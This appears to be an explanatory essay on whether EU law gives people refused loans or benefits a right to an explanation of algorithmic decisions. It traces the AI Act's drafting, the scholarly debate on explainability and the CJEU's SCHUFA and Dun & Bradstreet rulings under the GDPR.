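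Article 52, the separate rule on disclosing AI, would not have helped her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a duty to disclose that AI is used, as opposed to how. If the bank had offered the woman a chatbot to help her fill in her application, the chatbot's provider would have had to make sure she knew she was talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, but Article 52 did not require anyone to tell her about the software that scored the completed form.

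Even specialists confused the chatbot notice rule with other rules. Bordt and colleagues present it as a rule for systems that are not high-risk, although it applied to high-risk chatbots too. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, count it as part of human oversight and write that it makes "users" aware of the AI, but the notice was for the person talking to the chatbot, who was not a user as the proposal defined the term. The adopted Act moves these notices to Article 50.

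Under the proposal, the applicant would have received no information directly, because of how the Commission divided the work between the AI Act and data protection law. Under the adopted Act, the bank has to tell her that it used a high-risk system. According to recital 93, as reproduced by DATUREX, it should also tell her what the system is for, what type of decisions it makes and that she has a right to an explanation.

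### Did the software have to explain its scores?

A loan officer could read the manual, understand the scale and know the error rates, but still not know why a particular applicant scored 412 and not 500. Researchers who read the same articles disagreed about whether the proposal also required the software to show this, partly because they meant different things by "explain".

Gyevnar and colleagues, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, came closest to concluding that the proposal required explanations of individual decisions. They distinguished explanations produced before a system runs from those produced after a decision. They read the instructions for use and the "general logic" in the technical file as explanations of the first kind. Article 14 seemed to them to require the second kind as well, because it called for overseers to interpret outputs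 correctly and referred to interpretation tools.

*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) also identifies explainability duties in the proposal, but focuses more on their purpose. The duties were meant to enable users to operate the system correctly, and to let the provider, and later the authorities, check that it complied with the law. The paper finds both purposes in Article 29, because a bank can suspend a risky system only if it understands the system well enough to anticipate the risk. It defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". By that definition, a well-written manual counts even if the software never gives a reason for a score.

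Bordt and colleagues concluded that there was arguably no duty of explainability. They relied on recital 47, which called for only a "certain degree" of transparency, to be provided through documentation and instructions. In their view, the bank had to be able to interpret the output and understand broadly how the system arrived at it, but did not have to trace how the system had processed each piece of data. They argued that requiring complete traceability would have ruled out "black-box" models, whose inner workings people cannot follow, for every high-risk purpose, including medical devices, and that this might unduly hinder innovation. In a separate, technical argument, they doubted that explanations generated after a decision are reliable when the bank and the applicant have opposing interests.

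All three groups accept that the provider had to describe the system and help the bank interpret its output. They disagree about whether the officer was entitled to a reason for a particular score.

The text gives some support to each side. Article 13(1) was a design duty, and it would have added little if a manual could always satisfy it. The power to override an output also makes more sense if the overseer can see what produced it. But the provider could write down almost everything on the Article 13(3) list before the first sale, when there were no applicants yet. Article 14 required overseers to take account of whatever interpretation tools were available, without requiring providers to supply them.

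There were options between complete traceability and a general description. For example, software can show the three facts that lowered a score most without tracing everything it did. Bordt and colleagues' argument about banning black boxes does not rule out a duty to disclose only that much, but the proposal nowhere stated one. The proposal is better read as requiring output that was interpretable, in the sense that staff knew what a score meant and when to distrust it, and as requiring reasons for individual scores only where overseers could not do their job without them. Providers would have had ample room to argue that overseers did not need such reasons.

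A post published by the Mozilla Foundation suggests a stricter test, which is that the human supervisor should receive enough information about the model and the data it analysed to make an independent assessment by comparable methods. A loan officer, for example, would have to be able to assess the application and compare the result with the score, which would make oversight more than a formality. This standard is the author's own, and the post notes that Article 14 does not specify how providers should make supervision possible.

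The dispute hardly matters for the points-based scorecards that many lenders use, because the officer can read off the points for each answer. Gyevnar and colleagues call such simple models interpretable but add that they still need explaining, since a list of weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. The dispute matters most for models that combine hundreds of inputs in ways no officer could follow on paper. Gyevnar and colleagues consider a "full" understanding of these models' capacities and limitations impossible, so the softer wording of the adopted Article 14 seems a necessary correction.

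They also found practical problems with adding an explanation tool. The proposal did not define "output", so it was unclear whether the bank had to be able to interpret only the final score or also the internal values behind it. Many explanation tools would themselves have met the proposal's definition of an AI system. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that assessors should examine the tool and the scoring model together, because a wrong explanation can do more harm than no explanation. But if the two are treated as one system, improving the tool might count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment, even if every score stayed the same. A provider might therefore prefer to keep an outdated tool.

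### What the adopted Article 13 adds

Parliament and the Council added three items to the manual that bear on this dispute. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider's manual must describe, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output". It must also include, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, it must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Gyevnar and colleagues trace the logging requirement to a draft from the Czech presidency of the Council. The listed contents are now a minimum, because the new text uses the words "at least".

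The 2026 amendments did not touch this wording, which applies to Annex III systems from December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* notes.

The new items require providers to disclose any capability a high-risk system has to explain its outputs. A provider whose system has no such capability can apparently treat the item as inapplicable, and the phrase "where applicable" would make little sense if every high-risk system already had to explain its outputs. On this point the adopted text supports Bordt and colleagues' reading of the original. A bank comparing two products can now expect to learn from the manuals whether either can explain its scores. Engineers also have reason to take the new items seriously, since aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as a direct way of meeting them.

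Article 13 also doesn't fit well with the new right to an explanation. It still measures transparency by the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, while the duty to explain individual decisions is in Article 86, in a different chapter. A software company could argue that it has to make its product transparent enough for the bank to operate and monitor it, and that explaining a refusal to a customer is the bank's responsibility. The bank could reply that using a score "appropriately" includes being able to justify a refusal. Until a court or a standard settles this, a bank would be wise to ask about explanations before it buys the software.

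## Why did the proposal give refused applicants no right to an explanation?

No article of the proposal entitled a refused loan applicant to any information about a decision made with a high-risk system. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission wrote that the new transparency duties would go no further than the "minimum necessary information" that people need to seek an effective remedy, plus whatever the authorities needed for their work. An applicant could have taken this as a promise that she would get at least the minimum.

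The phrase comes from a passage on intellectual property, in which the Commission reassured companies that transparency would not disproportionately affect their rights. It capped how much had to be disclosed, but the Commission never drafted a matching minimum. The memorandum's promise of effective redress fits the articles only if an authority examines the records the software leaves and the applicant benefits when the authority acts. But most remedies start with a person who suspects a mistake, and the applicant would have had to decide whether to complain or sue before she knew why the bank had refused her.

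The checks looked likely to be understaffed. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce the whole Act, while the larger data protection authorities have hundreds. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the Commission's estimate dangerously optimistic.

### The Commission's case

The Commission's memorandum did not explain the omission, so its reasons must be partly inferred. The omission probably follows largely from the choice of product-safety law, which binds makers, sellers and, in this case, professional users. Lift passengers, for example, can expect a safe lift, but nobody owes them an account of how engineers tested the cable. Sovrano and colleagues called the proposal's version of explainability "compliance-oriented". Under a product-safety approach, explaining a refusal is part of lending rather than making software, and belongs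 in the law on credit or personal data.

The legal basis also favoured leaving out a right to an explanation. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market. It used the treaty's data protection article only for the limits on police use of biometric identification. But Article 114 still allowed the Commission to propose rights for individuals. On 30 June 2021, ten weeks after the AI proposal, the Commission used it to propose a consumer credit directive that would let borrowers demand a clear explanation if a lender assessed their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. Parliament and the Council adopted the directive in 2023.

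The credit proposal suggests that the Commission did not object to explanations but preferred to require them in other laws. It also suggests that the Commission did not think the GDPR gave borrowers enough of a right to an explanation. The Commission made no equivalent proposal for people claiming benefits.

There was a reasonable argument for leaving the GDPR alone. If two laws had each given applicants a right to an explanation, with different wording and exceptions, a bank might not have known which to follow, and two authorities might have given it different answers. The Commission's 2020 consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and several respondents warned against duplication, conflicting obligations and overregulation. But a large majority agreed that the law had gaps or that new legislation was necessary. The risk of duplication was a reason to draft a new right carefully, but it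 did not apply to cases the GDPR right did not cover.

Cost was another consideration. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost users of high-risk systems roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but it gave no figure for explaining decisions. If a lender refused 10,000 people a year and an employee needed 15 minutes to explain each refusal, explaining all of them would take 2,500 hours, more than one full-time job. If only one refused applicant in twenty asked for an explanation, it would take 125 hours. Cost is therefore a much stronger argument against a duty to explain every refusal than against a right to an explanation on request, which is the form Parliament later chose.

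The Commission also planned separate rules on liability, and in 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive, which *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) discusses alongside the AI Act. The directive would have let people claiming damages ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system, such as logs, documentation and data sets. In a recital, the Commission acknowledged that the AI Act gave an injured person no right of access to that information. The directive would have helped the loan applicant only once she had a plausible claim for damages, which is hard to put together without knowing why she was refused. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

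### What the critics wanted

Data protection authorities were among the first to object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published their Joint Opinion 5/2021 on 18 June 2021. In a passage quoted by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, they called the absence of the affected individual from the text "a blind spot" and noted that it contained no rights and remedies for such people. They had a stake in the law, since they also wanted data protection authorities to supervise it. But they knew the GDPR well and evidently did not think it made such rights unnecessary.

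Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were more concerned with enforcement than with explanations. The proposal gave the applicant no right to complain to a market surveillance authority, and it gave consumer groups no right to complain for her. It also gave neither of them a right to sue the provider or the bank for breaking its rules. Only those with duties under the proposal could challenge an authority's decisions, so a bank could contest an order to stop using its software, but the applicant could not contest an authority's failure to investigate. The lack of a right to complain matters because complaints have produced much of the EU's case law against powerful technology firms when regulators were reluctant to act.

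In the Commission's defence, EU law already required market surveillance authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, and a national court might have taken a breach of the Act into account in an ordinary damages claim. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention both possibilities but regard them as weak, because an authority could treat a complaint as just another piece of information when deciding what to check, and the outcome of a damages claim would have depended on national law. They also show that product laws can give a role to people other than companies and officials. Under the EU's timber regulation, for example, authorities should try to carry out checks when civil society groups or others raise substantiated concerns about an importer.

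A right to complain would not have been enough by itself, because an applicant who knows only that the bank refused her has little to put in a complaint. An explanation is also of limited use if she can do nothing with it.

In *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* (November 2021), Human Rights Watch argued that the draft would do too little to protect people from automated systems that wrongly cut or deny their benefits. Benefit claimants have an especially strong case for a quick explanation, because someone who loses her housing benefit may be behind on the rent within a month, and anything an authority discovers about the software a year later would come too late to prevent that.

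On 30 November 2021, more than a hundred organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, made the most specific demand in a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. They asked for a right to a clear and intelligible explanation of decisions taken with the help of AI systems covered by the Act. They also wanted effective remedies for individuals and a way for public interest organisations to complain. The phrase "with the help of" went further than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions because it included refusals by a loan officer who had read a score.

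*On the path to the future*, a 2022 journal article on transparency in the proposal, adds that public authorities would have depended on a private supplier's instructions to understand the software behind their decisions. Authorities generally have to give reasons for those decisions, but the supplier had no such duty towards claimants and had commercial reasons to keep details secret. A benefits office could therefore have followed the manual exactly and still been unable to write a proper refusal letter. The article concludes that the proposal was concerned with transparency for users of the systems, not for the people those users dealt with.

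Article 13 was a binding requirement, and providers who broke it could have faced fines, so the paper exaggerates when it describes transparency as largely left to self-regulated ethical frameworks. But it is right that providers could meet this requirement without considering what a claimant would need to know.

### Whom would the GDPR have missed?

The Commission's argument depends on whether the GDPR covered the people the AI Act left out. Broadly, the GDPR's special protection for automated decisions applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

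Suppose the bank's software rejects every application with a score below 450 and sends the refusal letter itself. The GDPR covered applicants refused this way, but in 2021 it was unclear what it entitled them to. Both Nannini and colleagues and *On the path to the future* describe a long dispute among scholars about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation and how detailed an explanation had to be. A right to an explanation in the AI Act would have overlapped with the GDPR for these applicants, but it could also have settled that dispute.

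The more serious gap appears if a loan officer sees the score of 412 and then refuses the loan. On the usual reading in 2021, a person had made the decision, so the special protection did not apply. The applicant could still request a copy of her personal data, which might include the score, but it would not necessarily explain why the score was low or how much it had affected the decision.

The proposal's rules on human oversight would have widened this gap. If a bank followed their spirit and let its staff make real decisions, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would not have applied, leaving customers with less protection under that law. The Commission nevertheless described the two laws as complementary. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap by treating some credit scores as automated decisions in themselves, but nobody could have counted on that ruling when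 the Commission made its proposal.

Benefit claimants were better placed in one respect, because most national laws in the EU require public authorities to give reasons, as *On the path to the future* notes, whether or not a computer was involved. A claimant refused by an official who had followed a software recommendation could therefore demand reasons even if the GDPR's rule did not apply. This duty would have helped her less if the official knew only that the software had recommended refusal. It might not have helped at all if a fraud score had only delayed her payment while an investigator looked into the claim, because there might have been no formal decision to explain.

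National legislators could have filled some of these gaps. France already had rules on algorithmic transparency in the public sector. Article 29 of the proposal preserved users' other duties under national law when they used high-risk systems, so a country could probably have required banks to explain refusals based on a credit score. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were less sure that national rules could cover systems that were not high-risk, because the proposal harmonised the rules for all AI systems but imposed duties on only a few. They thought France might have had to stop applying its transparency rules to the rest. If they were right, the proposal could have deprived some people of explanations they were due under national law, without requiring any new ones.

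The applicants most clearly left unprotected were those refused by a private company after an employee had considered the software's output. Few could have relied on a public authority's duty to give reasons or on the GDPR's rule for automated decisions. The credit directive was meant to help borrowers in this position, but not people refused other private services, such as life insurance, which the AI proposal did not list as high-risk anyway.

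### How the right got into the Act

Portugal raised the problem within months, in comments circulated in November 2021. It pointed out that the proposal did not oblige users to explain or justify their decisions to the people affected, and gave those people no right to demand it. It added that expressions such as "sufficiently transparent" gave providers a great deal of discretion in judging their own systems. Portugal thought the EU Charter's right to a reasoned decision might fill the gap for public bodies, but it wanted this written into the regulation rather than left to later disputes. The caution was sensible, since that article of the Charter is addressed to the EU's own institutions.

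Portugal's draft wording was more modest than its criticism. It would have required public authorities, but not banks, to tell people whether officials had used available information besides the AI system's output and whether they had considered alternative results. A claimant would still not have learned why her claim had failed.

In comments from the same month, Belgium suggested a reference to the GDPR's article on automated decisions but no changes to the proposal's article on transparency. That is compatible with the Commission's view that individual rights belonged in the GDPR, although Belgium did not make that argument.

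The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, lists the main changes in the first partial compromise, and a right to an explanation is not among them. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, produced the compromise, and by then eighteen member states had sent written contributions. The draft added insurance to the high-risk list, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and protected people from systems that exploit their social or economic situation. Slovenia was thus willing to protect more people, but through duties and bans rather than rights that they could invoke. The omission is weak evidence of opposition to an explanation right, because Slovenia had run out of time to deal with Articles 8 to 22, which included most of the rules on transparency and oversight.

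The Council's agreed position of December 2022 is better evidence, because by then the governments had discussed the whole text for well over a year and still did not include a right to an explanation. They did, however, make clear that anyone could complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, which met part of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection. Nannini and colleagues examined the version put before national ambassadors in late November and found stronger requirements for technical documentation, instructions with illustrative examples and guidance on reading logs. They judged that the changes moved the emphasis towards traceability and oversight and away from people's demands for explanations.

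Parliament took longer to reach its position but went further. In April 2022 the two lead committees, on the internal market and civil liberties, proposed letting the Commission enter a provider's premises and ask for explanations, which would have helped inspectors but not applicants. In September the legal affairs committee proposed giving individuals a right to an explanation of the decision-making procedure, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data.

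These amendments came from a committee of Parliament, which had yet to vote on its own position. Nannini and colleagues write that the amendments did not make it into the November text, which they call the final draft. That text was the Council's position for the coming negotiation with Parliament. Neither institution had to include the other's ideas, so the omission does not show that the right had been considered and rejected.

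Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work in Parliament. Under their leadership, the committees prepared the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) in May, which show that members had moved far from a pure product-safety approach. The amendments called for even the officials who approve outside assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights, where applicable, and for civil society to have a say in technical standards.

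On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new Article 68c let people ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believed it harmed their health, safety, fundamental rights or socio-economic well-being. The deployer had to explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data, much as the legal affairs committee had suggested. Members voted on the text as a whole, so the large majority does not show how many of them cared about this article.

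Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023 that kept the right in a narrower form, as Article 86. The list of harms no longer includes socio-economic well-being, which makes the right harder to use for someone whose main complaint is that she can't get a mortgage. The deployer also no longer has to explain the input data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the adopted article as requiring explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

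Parliament, its legal affairs committee, civil society groups and at least one government, Portugal's, supported the right to an explanation. The Council's negotiating position included no such right, and the talks produced a weaker one than Parliament had wanted, so some governments presumably resisted parts of it, but the texts do not show which ones or why. They may have worried about trade secrets, costs for banks and public offices, or overlap with the GDPR.

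Parliament's version had applied alongside the GDPR, but the negotiators dealt with the overlap by applying the adopted right only to the extent that EU law does not already provide for it elsewhere. The Commission could have put a similar clause in its 2021 draft, which would have given the loan officer's customer an explanation without giving a second one to people the GDPR already protected.

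## What explanation does the GDPR already guarantee?

If a fully automated decision denies someone a service, they can require the organisation responsible to explain how it used their personal data to reach that decision. Whether the GDPR gave people this right was still disputed when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed it only in February 2025. The right still does not cover refusals where a person, such as a bank employee, makes a genuine decision.

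### The provisions

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. A bank is the controller for its loan applications, and a credit agency is the controller for the scores it calculates from its own files. A company that sells scoring software to a bank but never handles the applicants' data is not a controller, so applicants cannot demand anything from it under the GDPR.

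Under Article 13, a bank that collects data from an applicant must tell her at that time whether it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers. If it does, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing could mean for her. Article 14 requires the bank to provide the same information, normally within a month, when the data come from another source, such as a credit agency. Banks usually put all this in a privacy notice, which they write for all applicants before deciding on any application. An applicant can learn from the notice that the bank scores income, debts and payment history, but not why it refused her application.

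Article 15(1)(h) repeats the phrase about meaningful information, but the applicant has to ask for it. She can ask at any time, including after a refusal, and the bank must normally answer within a month, free of charge. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

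Article 22 does not mention explanations. The word appears only in recital 71, which adds to these safeguards a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. It is also unclear whether "such assessment" means the software's evaluation or the human review that follows.

### The dispute as it stood in 2021

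In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the phrase caught on. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They argued that people had only a right to be informed about how a system works in general, not to be given the reasons for a particular decision.

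They based part of their argument on Article 22, which does not include an explanation in its list of minimum safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted to put an explanation in the article itself, but the negotiators left it in the recital, so the omission looks deliberate.

The other main argument Wachter and her co-authors made was that a bank gives the Article 13 notice before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" can only refer there to the system in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they thought it required the same information. They also pointed out that "envisaged consequences", the phrase that follows in both articles, refers to what a decision might do in the future.

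Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued from the word "meaningful" that the information must make sense to the person who receives it, who is rarely an engineer, and must be useful to her, at least for exercising her rights under the GDPR. A description that would fit every applicant does little to help someone contest a refusal.

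Selbst and Powles also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision as neatly as their opponents did. A scoring model gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, so an applicant who has a scorecard's full points table and knows what she wrote on the form can work out her own score and see where she lost points.

The drafting history was the hardest point for Selbst and Powles to answer, but it shows only that the negotiators declined to put an explanation in Article 22. It does not settle the meaning of Article 15, which is worded differently. The argument from timing was weaker, because an Article 15 request made after a refusal would be nearly pointless if the bank could answer it by sending the privacy notice again.

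In guidelines revised in February 2018, data protection authorities told controllers to find simple ways of describing the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but said they did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Guidelines do not bind courts, however, and in 2021 a bank that sent a refused applicant a general description of its scoring could reasonably argue that it had done enough.

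### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells companies scores estimating how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. A woman known in the court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had given the lender negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

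SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained in 2018 to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court noticed that the woman might not get an explanation from either company. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic to her. The lender might have to, but it could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In October 2021, less than six months after the AI Act was proposed, the court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

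In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court found that the scoring met each of the Article's conditions: the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

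The ruling changes which step must be "solely" automated for Article 22 to apply. In 2021, lawyers usually asked whether a human was involved in the bank's refusal. The CJEU looked at whether a human was involved in calculating the score, which is rarely the case, and then at how heavily the bank relied on that score. A loan officer who signs every refusal therefore no longer keeps the case outside Article 22 if the officer almost always follows the agency's score.

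The CJEU read the article this way because, if the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose scores play this determining role is therefore breaking the law unless it can rely on one of the exceptions.

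The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether SCHUFA could do so. The only German provision that might have authorised its scoring regulated the use of scores, not their calculation, and the court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The German government proposed new rules on scoring in February 2024, but the bill lapsed with the early election a year later.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended the SCHUFA ruling from credit to public services within two weeks. The Austrian employment service had software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they were likely to get. A lower court had found no automated decision because advisers made the final decision. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the estimate could itself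 be an automated decision if advisers relied heavily on it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The SCHUFA judgment widened the group of people who could ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions, but left largely undefined what they would receive. The CJEU considered that question in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

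A mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had already given her essentially a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

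In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, and she had to sue again.

By this time there were signs that the explanation was false as well as lacking in detail. According to the information the agency had sent CK, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

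The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to say what the agency would have to disclose. The expert wanted it to disclose the data about CK that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

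#### A right to an explanation, but not to the formula

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the word "meaningful", on which Selbst and Powles had relied. The language versions of the GDPR differ slightly on this word. The Dutch and Portuguese texts require useful information, the Romanian text relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish texts something closer to important information. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

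The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that they cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. It also relied on recital 71 in concluding that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". This right covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned.

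The ruling showed that Selbst and Powles were largely right. Wachter and her co-authors were correct that Article 22 lists no right to an explanation and that recital 71 cannot create one, but the Court found the right in Article 15 and used the recital only to interpret that article. Their warning about the narrow scope of Article 22 has proved more accurate, because the right still applies only to automated decisions.

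The Court did not endorse the expert's list, holding that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The GDPR requires controllers to communicate with people in clear and plain language, and most applicants would learn nothing from a page of coefficients. Even when a controller, such as a bank, chooses software that is hard to explain, it must still describe the procedure and principles so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used, and how.

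This protects applicants from a company that overwhelms them with technical detail. It disadvantages the few who could use that detail, such as an applicant with a statistician helping her, because a company can now say that the law does not require the formula. But the judgment holds only that the formula is not enough by itself, and does not forbid a controller from supplying it alongside a plain explanation.

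#### What a different answer would have changed

The CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the controller to give what is known as a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

Suppose the applicant in the loan case scored 412, the bank requires at least 450, and its scorecard deducts 40 points for a missed payment and 25 for having moved recently. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 452 and got the loan. Without the move, she would have scored 437, which is still too low. If the bank tells her this, she knows that the missed payment was decisive, and she can object if she never missed one. The bank has not revealed the rest of its points table.

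The Court wrote that the national judges "could" accept such information. It did not require controllers to provide it or say which variations they should describe. A bank that mentioned only the recent move would have given her a true but not very useful explanation.

#### An account of what really happened

The explanation must concern the procedure and principles "actually applied". This wording matters in CK's case because the agency had given her a different result from the one in the profile it passed to the phone company. According to the CJEU, she was entitled to see that profile, and the agency had to explain why the results differed. A controller may simplify its explanation, but it must still describe the procedure it used.

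It is less clear how CK could verify the company's explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to do so, since a company could otherwise give false information with little risk. The CJEU answered only in part. The ordinary right of access lets her check that the data about her are correct, but nothing in the judgment entitles her to enough material to recalculate the score, so someone with more powers has to do that for her.

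#### Trade secrets

Under the CJEU's ruling, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much of the information the applicant may see.

Previously, a company could assert a trade secret and leave the applicant to challenge it, as SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both did. Now the company cannot judge its own claim, and national legislators cannot decide the matter in advance. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because access and secrecy must be weighed against each other case by case. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, on which the Court relied, trade secrets may limit access but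 do not justify refusing all information.

A court could handle the expert's list of other people's scores the same way. It could compare CK's score with those of similar customers without showing her their names or scores, and tell her whether the agency had described its method truthfully.

The procedure only begins once there is a dispute, and disputes are slow. CK had a final judgment in her favour in October 2019, but the CJEU did not rule until more than five years later, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far, so the ruling helps most applicants only if companies follow it without being sued.

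### Refusals that the GDPR does not explain

After the two judgments, an applicant's right to an explanation depends heavily on how the bank organises its work.

| How the refusal comes about | Can she require an explanation of the logic? |
|---|---|
| The bank's software rejects every score below 450 without review | Yes, from the bank |
| A credit agency supplies the score, and the bank refuses almost everyone with a low one | Yes, from the agency |
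| The bank calculates the score itself, and its staff almost always follow it | Probably, from the bank |
| Staff weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it | No |

The third row is uncertain because the CJEU's answer in SCHUFA concerned a credit agency that sends a score to somebody else. Part of its reasoning does not fit a bank that scores its own applicants, since no information gets lost between two companies. But its broad reading of "decision" would fit, and it would be strange if a bank could escape Article 22 by doing the scoring itself. The Austrian employment case also suggests that Article 22 can cover in-house scoring, because the employment office's own advisers used the estimate.

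A bank that bought its software would then have to give the applicant an explanation of a model it did not build, which it could hardly do without the provider's help.

The exact boundary between the third and fourth rows is unclear. A bank whose officers refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores is clearly drawing strongly on the score, while one whose officers refuse 600 probably is not. The Court did not need to set a threshold because its case involved refusals of "almost all" such applicants. An applicant also has no way of knowing her bank's refusal rate, which the bank has little reason to disclose.

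Token human involvement does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and national courts have looked at what staff actually do. In April 2023, before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It ordered the company to explain those decisions.

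If the loan officer is really involved in the decision, for example by also reading the applicant's bank statements and telephoning her employer before refusing, the gap that existed in 2021 remains. The applicant can ask the bank to correct mistakes in her data, but Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle her to an explanation of the score.

The GDPR requires controllers to describe the logic of a decision "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, which suggests that the duty may also cover other decisions. But the phrase leaves those decisions undefined, and the CJEU limited its answer in Dun & Bradstreet to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. For now, people refused a service after a genuine human review have to seek an explanation under other laws, such as Article 86 of the adopted AI Act and the 2023 consumer credit directive.

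National law can also limit what benefit claimants are told about automated decisions. It can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU must include at least human intervention and the chance to object. Claimants still have a right to meaningful information, but Article 23 of the GDPR lets national law restrict that right for certain public purposes, including social security, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. A government could use this to keep the workings of its fraud detection from claimants, though a blanket exclusion would be risky after Dun & Bradstreet.

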